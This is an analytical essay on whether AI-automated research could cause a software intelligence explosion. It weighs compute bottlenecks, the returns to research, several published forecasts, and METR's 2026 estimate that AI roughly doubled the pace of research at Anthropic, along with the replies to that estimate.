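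The economic data also count workers without adjusting for how smart or fast they are. Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. This exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 for unlimited labour at ρ = −0.4, so either the guess is too high or the value of ρ taken from manufacturing is too low, and eight guesses are too few to tell which. The best researchers may also have done better partly because they got more compute than their colleagues.

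Davidson considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below thirty times somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on what a lab could do with unlimited talent and on conversations with AI researchers. He admits that a sceptic can simply accept a low ceiling. His range also depends on equal weights. With Ho and Whitfill's weight on compute, ρ = −0.2 already gives a ceiling he would find implausible, so he would have to move ρ closer to 0 or lower his estimate of the maximum speed.

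His last reply is that a lab needs only one way around the compute bottleneck for an explosion to happen. It might find better ways to extrapolate from small runs, build better software tools around a model, or find a way for models to generate their own training data. The formula treats all research as one process, so this is a fair objection to it. But several of these approaches may yield only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, even a perfect programmer can only double it.

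### What Davidson's 10 to 40% refers to

In spring 2025 Davidson tentatively put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without needing more hardware. The estimate is not the chance that AI speeds up AI research or that superintelligence arrives, and he gave no date for it. If a lab's algorithms became 27 times as efficient in a year, the lab would have made three years' progress at the usual rate of threefold a year. It would still fall well short of Davidson's threshold, even though it would be far ahead of its rivals.

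If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 100,000-fold gain takes about ten and a half years. Achieving it in one year would require progress to average more than ten times today's pace. With equal weights, ρ = −0.4 rules this out. At ρ = −0.2 the lab would need about 1,000 times today's labour, and at ρ = 0 about 110 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But if algorithms already improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues collect, the same gain is only five years' progress, and even ρ = −0.4 would just allow it in one year.

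Davidson's range overlaps with Erdil's estimate of 10 to 20% for an explosion of similar size, although the two take opposite positions on bottlenecks. Kokotajlo's estimate is further from Davidson's than Erdil's is.

### Evidence from 2026, and a possible test

Research from 2026 has not settled the value of ρ. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks "mixed". They conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether they have to. They base the first conclusion on a study by Whitfill and Wu, who have since described its findings as inconclusive in work with Cunningham and colleagues.

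*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. This σ mainly describes how well more work on one research task can make up for less work on another, and its central value comes from an existing model of AI and the economy. It is therefore not a new estimate of how well labour can substitute for compute, though every value in the range would make the two complements if it were read that way. The paper models the inference compute that runs AI researchers and explicitly leaves out experiment compute. An explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations, and a shortage of experiments, if it matters at all, would lower that figure.

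Labs could test whether researchers can make up for scarce compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

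The managers' answers would not distinguish most values of ρ, because doubling labour is too small a change. With equal weights, twice the labour makes research 1.38 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 1.41 times as fast at ρ = 0, and no manager could tell the two apart. The survey could still detect the extreme case in Whitfill and Wu's large-experiment version, where extra researchers add almost nothing. To separate the other values, a lab would have to give a team about a hundred times its usual labour while keeping its chips the same. The formula then predicts research 3.9 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 10 times as fast at ρ = 0. A lab could run enough AI agents for that experiment, though it could not hire enough people.

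## Whether software gains compound or fade

Even if AI researchers always had enough compute for their experiments, their progress could slow down, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Better software makes AI researchers more productive and lets a lab run more of them on the same chips, but the remaining improvements are harder to find.

Economists summarise this race in a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, the total must quadruple for efficiency to double.

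Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Suppose that hardware is fixed and that doubling software efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers. At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes the same time. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.78 times as much work, so the doubled workforce takes 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much work and therefore 1.35 times as long.

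| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 20 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 87 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| All ten (about a 1,000-fold gain) | 27 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

Compounding and fading gains look similar at first. Two doublings take about 11 months if gains compound (r = 1.2) and 14 months if they fade (r = 0.7), and nobody measures software efficiency well enough to reliably tell these apart. So a lab could automate its research and not know for a year or more whether its gains were compounding.

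Taken literally, r = 1.2 also means that software becomes infinitely efficient after 55 months, which can't happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this kind of growth requires the generation time (the time to go once around the feedback loop) to fall rapidly towards zero. That is hard if a lab has to spend months training each new model. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, so ruling out the infinite case doesn't rule out a very fast one.

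### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gave most weight to language models, for which Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Eth and Davidson thought this was too slow because it leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Another analysis found that the amount of text a model of given ability can process per dollar doubled every 3.6 months, which they thought was too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about six months, or a fourfold gain per year. Using the number of human researchers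 to measure effort, they concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

The pace of software gains varies widely across other fields. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every 4 months in the game of Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota, though the game estimates are rough and cover short periods. In one analysis of computer algorithms in general, nearly half of the algorithm classes barely improved on large problems over several decades.

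Economists also find that industries from farming to semiconductors need ever more research to keep improving at the same rate, as Cunningham and colleagues note. AI could be different because its product can do the research, so a better model can help to design its successor.

Eth and Davidson's comparison leaves out two things, one that would raise r and one that would lower it. Efficiency measures miss new abilities, such as those that came from training chatbots on human feedback, so software may have improved more than measured, which would make r higher. But the researchers also had much more compute every year, and counting only people attributes to them progress that came partly from chips, which makes r look higher than it is.

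Cunningham and colleagues show that, when growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier labs have grown two- to threefold a year. If research effort grows 2.5-fold a year, the published estimates of algorithmic progress imply the following returns to research.

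| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Implied r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 0.44 | 2.4 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5× | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pretraining, single estimate for all sizes | 3× | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| Whole training process, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling | 4× | 1.5 | 0.79 |
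| Whole training process, higher estimate | 10× | 2.5 | 0.66 |

So the evidence is consistent with both an explosion and a rapid slowdown. Estimates of r also depend on what counts as research effort. AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and if total research effort grew that fast, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an r of 0.92 instead of 1.2.

### Gains that need large training runs

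Hans Gundlach and co-authors argued in 2025 that many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. If those rates held for ten years, algorithms would become about 58 times as efficient for small models and about 9,500 times as efficient for frontier models.

This supports the argument that hardware is a limit, because a lab whose hardware stopped growing would lose the part of its progress that depends on ever larger runs. The lab could still train large models on its existing chips, so its progress wouldn't fall all the way to the small-model rate. But at the frontier rate, r is only just 1 in the table, so even a small loss would make progress slow down.

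Gains that depend on scale also make hardware a bigger advantage. Suppose two labs read the same papers for three years, but one trains frontier models and the other can afford only small ones. At Gundlach's rates, the same methods make the larger lab's algorithms about 16 times as efficient and the smaller lab's about 3.4 times. A rival who steals or copies a method may still need many chips to benefit from it.

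Patel and Han, however, found that better data explains more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs do. If careful filtering helps a small run as much as a large one, a lab with fixed hardware would keep more of its usual progress. Their finding doesn't show whether filtering helps both equally, because data improvements can also depend on scale.

Falling prices might suggest that software gains compound. If the amount of text a model can process per dollar doubles every 3.6 months, as in the analysis that Forethought cites, the cost of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Eth and Davidson think better software probably accounts for most of that fall.

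But prices alone don't show how much of a fall came from better algorithms and how much from cheaper chips, fuller use of those chips or thinner profit margins. A company may also have distilled a small, cheap model from a large, expensive one, in which case the saving depended on the larger model's hardware. The trend also tracks the cost of tasks AI could already do, whereas self-improvement requires AI to do something new. Even a perfect measure of software efficiency would supply only one of the two quantities needed to calculate r, the other being the amount of research that produced the gain.

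### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned estimates of this kind into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They gave about a 60% chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software alone will produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will produce more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, with more compute and better software each contributing half, so three years of progress from software alone means six years of software progress.

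For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. By one estimate, effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a 1,000-fold gain. At that rate, Davidson's separate threshold for an explosion, a 100,000-fold gain in a year, would compress five years of progress into one.

The forecast starts from AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Davidson and Houlden consider such AI less capable than the AI Futures Project's SAR, so a forecast that started from SAR should be faster. They hold compute fixed, although it would probably keep growing, and assume that nobody pauses to check the new models for safety. They then choose ranges for three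 numbers:

- The new AI immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjustments for scarce compute and for AI becoming smarter.
- Software can improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits.

They sample from these ranges many times and count how often each outcome occurs. The range for r gives roughly a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

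The forecast's main probabilities depend little on that acceleration. If r were exactly 1 and software had no limits, the initial speed-up would stay constant. Six years of software progress in one year would then require an initial speed-up of at least 6, and about 60% of Davidson and Houlden's range lies above that. Ten years of overall progress in one year would require at least 20, and about 17% of the range lies above that. These probabilities are almost the same as in the full forecast. Someone who doubts that software gains compound can therefore still expect a year of very fast progress, as long as progress doesn't slow down soon after the initial speed-up.

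So the evidence for the jump matters a lot, and it is thin. Five AI researchers guessed that this much extra labour would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5, which Davidson and Houlden convert to 10 times for software. When the researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average was 14 times, or 28 for software. The forecast also assumes that labour and compute can replace each other well enough to avoid a hard ceiling. With the less favourable ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, 900 times the labour makes software progress only 4.8 times as fast, which is too slow to produce three years of progress in one.

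Davidson and Houlden don't expect acceleration to last, because they assume r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 a sixth of the way to those limits. By then, software is between 10 and about 460 times as efficient as it was at the start, depending on where the limits are. Progress then begins to slow, though it may stay far above today's pace for some time.

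They call the result a rough calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. They think AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast over the year and might be more than ten times as fast, but that a thirtyfold speedup would take a major change in how AI works. The median scenario in *AI 2027* is near the fast end of their range, with only about a 20% chance of an even faster explosion. Erdil and Barnett are near the slow end, because they doubt that an explosion would make algorithms more than about ten times as efficient in total.

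### How a real acceleration could fade

An estimate of r for AI research as a whole can hide that AI is better at some parts of the work than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that uses compute for two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, making the improvable one ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55% of what it was, and no further improvement to it can cut the total below 50%. Progress would be rapid at first, then stall unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

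AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. The self-improvement loop would then run inside the lab, while a shortage of good data held back progress on tasks such as running a business. Patel thinks this is unlikely to last because learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, for example, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. He expects AI that is narrowly good at machine-learning research to produce as much general progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

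Lambert argues that as a lab adds compute and agents, more of their work is lost or repeated. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence would make the next one harder. Lambert's argument is a good reason to expect r to fall, but it doesn't establish how fast. Progress can accelerate even while each improvement is harder to find than the last, as it does at r = 1.2, where each doubling takes 78% more work than the one before.

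### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself and expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He bases his estimate of the loop's strength on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

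In that model, the strength of the loop is the product of three effects: how much better algorithms improve a model's capabilities, how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and how much that effort improves algorithms. As with Yudkowsky's k, the gains die out if the strength is below 1 and compound if it is above 1, even with no growth in human staff or chips. Naam estimates the strength at 0.1 to 0.2, so a 10% improvement in algorithms would lead to only another 1 to 2% in the next round.

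Cunningham and colleagues also concluded in September that the loop was too weak, but by a much smaller margin. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated from engineers' reports that the figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it was rising. If models gained 15 points in a year, research productivity would have to grow about eightfold, but at 9% a point it would grow only 3.6-fold.

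That puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6, so it would need to be only 1.7 times stronger. On the same scale, Naam's estimate would mean that each point adds only 1.5 to 3%. The gap probably comes from the data, since both estimates use the same model. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show that the loop is weak. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam reads those data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Engineers' reports of their own productivity suggest a larger effect, but may overstate it. In notes for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the paper's calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

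Even a loop that can't sustain itself may speed up progress a lot. If human staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, a loop with a constant strength of k eventually makes algorithms improve 1/(1 − k) times as fast as they would without feedback. At 0.6 that is 2.5 times as fast, and at Naam's values it is 1.1 to 1.25 times. But if staff and chips grew half as fast, algorithms would still improve only half as fast, with or without feedback. Someone who thinks the loop's strength is high but below 1 therefore has good reason to care about the supply of chips, since feedback multiplies the progress that chips bring.

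In his next piece, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel can greatly increase what AI can do. Duplicated work does weaken compounding. The table of doublings at the start of this section assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If doubling the researchers made progress only 23% faster, each doubling at r = 1.2 would take 0.97 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89. Software gains would still compound, but so slowly that it might take years to notice.

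Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is strong evidence against Naam's claim. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with a loop that should eventually speed up progress by a quarter at most, unless coding agents gave research a one-off boost that will soon wear off. But it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because a loop strength of 0.5 would be enough to double the pace. Smith adds that METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index and on data that outsiders can't see.

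The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas took a middle position about a week after METR's report. According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs would be expected if r were below 1, but they are also compatible with r above 1, since labs have been buying more chips as well as doing more research. Distinguishing between these cases would require knowing how much of the recent speed-up came from AI labour and how much from additional compute.

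## What the speed-up at Anthropic shows about labour and compute

Only the labs have the data that could separate the effects of AI labour from those of compute, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders see some of it. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team worked at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), estimates a twofold speed-up for well-specified tasks, compared with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

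### What METR measured

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends a lot on the method of analysis. Other methods gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

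Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also make it hard to see progress as steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the company's public models could see it that way.

All these numbers measure performance on tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with the research abilities of public models.

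METR's guess that AI's share is 80% applies only to the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. It was more confident in its conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR found AI assisting research but did not find automated research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, and Anthropic's researchers saw only "signs of life" of it doing so.

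Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to separate the effects of labour and compute. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about how to combine it.

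### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that AI must speed up researchers much more than twofold to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

First, researchers improve only the software. Suppose that software and training compute each used to contribute half of a lab's progress, and that training compute keeps growing at the same rate. For overall progress to be twice as fast, software progress has to be three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

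Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which gives the square-root rule from the discussion of the H200 shipment. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, the labour uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, so a twofold speed-up requires a fourfold uplift and a threefold speed-up requires a ninefold one.

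Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, Anthropic kept up its pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. Its human workforce still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift may need to be about 10.

A tenfold uplift in this sense is worth more than ten times the staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration. In April he wrote in Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached even a fourfold acceleration.

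Cotra's figure fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own uplift at about 12. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with much better tools, so their estimates may be more accurate, but they are still only weak support for Cotra's figure.

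The second step is also sensitive to the formula. Giving labour slightly more weight (an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5) lowers the range from 4 to 9 to about 3.5 to 7.4. If compute is harder to replace, with a ρ of −0.4, which some critics take from manufacturing, the range becomes about 5 to 22. With a ρ of −1 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could make software progress three times as fast.

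The inference also assumes that the pace of progress doubled. If the true speed-up were 1.4 times and AI caused 80% of it, AI would have made overall progress 1.32 times as fast. That is just above the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had forecast for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Under Cotra's method, a labour uplift of only 2.2 to 2.7 times would then be enough to explain it.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

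Another way to estimate the labour uplift is from researchers' output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa worked out what this would mean for research (Kwa, 2026), though this was his personal view and others at METR disagreed with it.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If it took half of the researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest formula for the increase in research labour raises the increase in code to the power of one half, so eight times the code gives 2.83 times the research labour.

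This result hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than the simple formula assumes. In Kwa's table, σ measures how easily code can replace a researcher's other work, such as thinking and writing. (It is separate from the σ for labour and compute.)

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
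| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend the time they save on the other work. They then spend few hours coding, so they could produce eight times the code only if AI had made them extremely fast at it, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their day coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. The uplift is a little under 3 in both cases.

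The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI probably helps most with the least important code, and allowing for this lowered Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines, though the estimate was very rough. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to around 2. Some of the code is also barely useful. People at METR, for example, have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, which nobody would have coded by hand. Some researchers may also write more code because it has become more fun.

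Other errors would make the estimate too low. If AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settled on an estimate of about 2.5 for coding agents alone.

Kwa converted the labour uplift into a research speed-up using a formula from Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. So even if code output really did increase eightfold, research could still be less than twice as fast as before.

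In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt had made a similar point about an earlier stage. He estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

Better models could explain some of the gap between Kwa's 2.5 in July and Cotra's 10 in November. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This is a big gain between two generations of models, but it comes from one well-defined task and doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI.

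### Tadepalli's reply: count the extra experiments

Another possible explanation for the gap is that researchers also got more chips, as Tadepalli (2026) argued on 28 November in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers more productive, the lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, because each extra chip now lets them test more or better ideas.

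Tadepalli uses the same formula as Kwa. It implies that if researchers become twice as productive and chip prices stay the same, the lab does best to double its experiment compute too. Labour then multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, so together they double it. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. If the 80% that METR attributed to AI is split this way, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and compute for 36%. The remaining 20% still comes from other causes.

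METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because Anthropic could have kept training compute on its previous trend while greatly increasing the compute for experiments.

METR also reported no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can add more compute. The interviews fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher who said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another said that code no longer held them back and that only "ideas & compute" did.

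If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's second step greatly overestimates the labour uplift AI must provide. When labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, research speeds up by that factor, so there is no need to square the speed-up to find the required uplift.

| Overall speed-up | Labour uplift if experiment compute stays on its old path | Labour uplift if experiment compute rises with labour |
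| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 2.2–2.7 | 1.5–1.6 |
| 1.9 times | 4.3–6.0 | 2.1–2.4 |
| 2.8 times | 10–15 | 3.2–3.9 |

*Uplift needed before ideas get harder to find, if 80% of the speed-up comes from AI and the compute added because of it, and software produced half to two thirds of earlier progress. The middle column gives labour and compute equal weight.*

For METR's central estimate, the last column is close to Kwa's 2.5. One can therefore accept METR's finding without believing in a tenfold uplift, though the match doesn't prove that Anthropic added the chips.

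### How strong the reply is

Tadepalli's post does not measure Anthropic's experiment compute. It shows what a lab should have done if extra compute cost the same per unit as before. That assumption is probably false. To get more compute for experiments, a lab has to buy chips or take them from training and customers. Anthropic has had to ration compute among its customers, so extra compute probably cost it more per unit than the compute it already had.

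If compute were more expensive, Anthropic would add fewer chips, so AI would account for more of the acceleration. But according to Barlark, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. By the formula, that is 80% of the acceleration that AI and compute explain together, or 64% of the whole acceleration. If labour and compute are complements, as the interviews suggest, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with every doubling.

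Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its chips. This would give AI the same 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. For example, if its researchers had become four times as productive, it would have raised their experiment compute to only about 1.5 times what it had already planned. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, because dividing up compute is among the most important decisions a frontier lab makes.

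The exponents could also be wrong. AI would account for nearly all of the speed-up if labour's weight were 90%, but labs spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If their spending reflects what each input contributes, labour's weight is probably below 55%.

Public figures on Anthropic's spending offer a partial check. The company's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI (You). If Anthropic's experiment compute had also been growing fourfold a year, the company would have had to increase it eight- to tenfold within a year to reach 2.1 to 2.4 times the trend. Todd calculated in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but even with that growth, such an increase in compute would be difficult.

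Spending in the third quarter of 2026 was more than double the quarterly average for the first half. If the two estimates count the same things, spending was growing eight- or ninefold a year. But part of the money went on serving customers, part of the increase may reflect higher prices, and chips that arrived in August could have contributed little to the models METR assessed by October. The true share of AI labour therefore probably lies between Tadepalli's 44% and METR's 80%.

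METR does not appear to have answered Tadepalli by early December. It may not need to change its number, because the two figures can measure different things. Anthropic would have had no reason to buy the additional chips if AI had not improved, so in that sense AI caused their contution too. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted it this way. His own figure is closer to what would happen if AI improved as it did but Anthropic did not get the additional chips, which is the important case for an argument about hardware. If labour and experiment compute both grow 2.4-fold, software progress becomes 2.4 times as fast. If labour grows 2.4-fold but experiment compute does not grow, it becomes 1.6 times as fast.

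### Anthropic's own threshold

The same uncertainty affects the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automating the research caused the acceleration, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

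Over 2026 Anthropic moved gradually towards saying that it had met them. In April it described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. There, Anthropic called a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

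METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. But because the announcement is partly a forecast, it adds less to METR's evidence than it might seem to.

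Tadepalli's argument makes the second condition harder to apply. If AI labour produced only 44% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it alone made progress about 1.4 times as fast, and compute and other causes produced the rest. Anthropic could reply that the additional compute was worth buying only because of AI. The policy's wording is unclear on whether gains from that compute count as AI's contribution, which determines whether a lab that doubles its pace by giving AI researchers more chips has crossed the threshold.

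### Why both camps can cite the same report

Someone with a short timeline can point out that the part of the forecast that was hardest to believe has started to happen. AI is speeding up AI research, METR saw no obstacle in the coming year, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier within days. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also updated strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon.

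He changed his mind less about what would follow. Better models had increased the amount of useful research labour much more than he had thought, but he was still unsure what additional labour could achieve on fixed hardware. He argued that the report rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, which he had heard from economists, because research sped up even though only the growth of labour, and not that of compute, had accelerated. He still found it plausible that bottlenecks would appear later, and he thought an explosion "far from inevitable".

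Sixteen days later, Tadepalli questioned the premise of that argument. If experiment compute grew as fast as labour, the speed-up is consistent with even the strongest view about bottlenecks. A lab whose researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments will still double its pace if it doubles both labour and experiment compute. METR's public evidence can't rule this out, because it shows that training compute did not accelerate but doesn't show whether experiment compute did.

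*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) replied to METR within two days that researchers who write code faster still have to wait for chips, power and clean data, so their speed only puts more pressure on the hardware. The measured speed-up shows that the wait was not long enough to cancel the gain. A better argument for the hardware camp is that the wait may have been short because Anthropic kept buying chips. If so, METR's finding of no bottleneck applies to a company whose supply of compute is still growing, and would not apply if that growth stopped.

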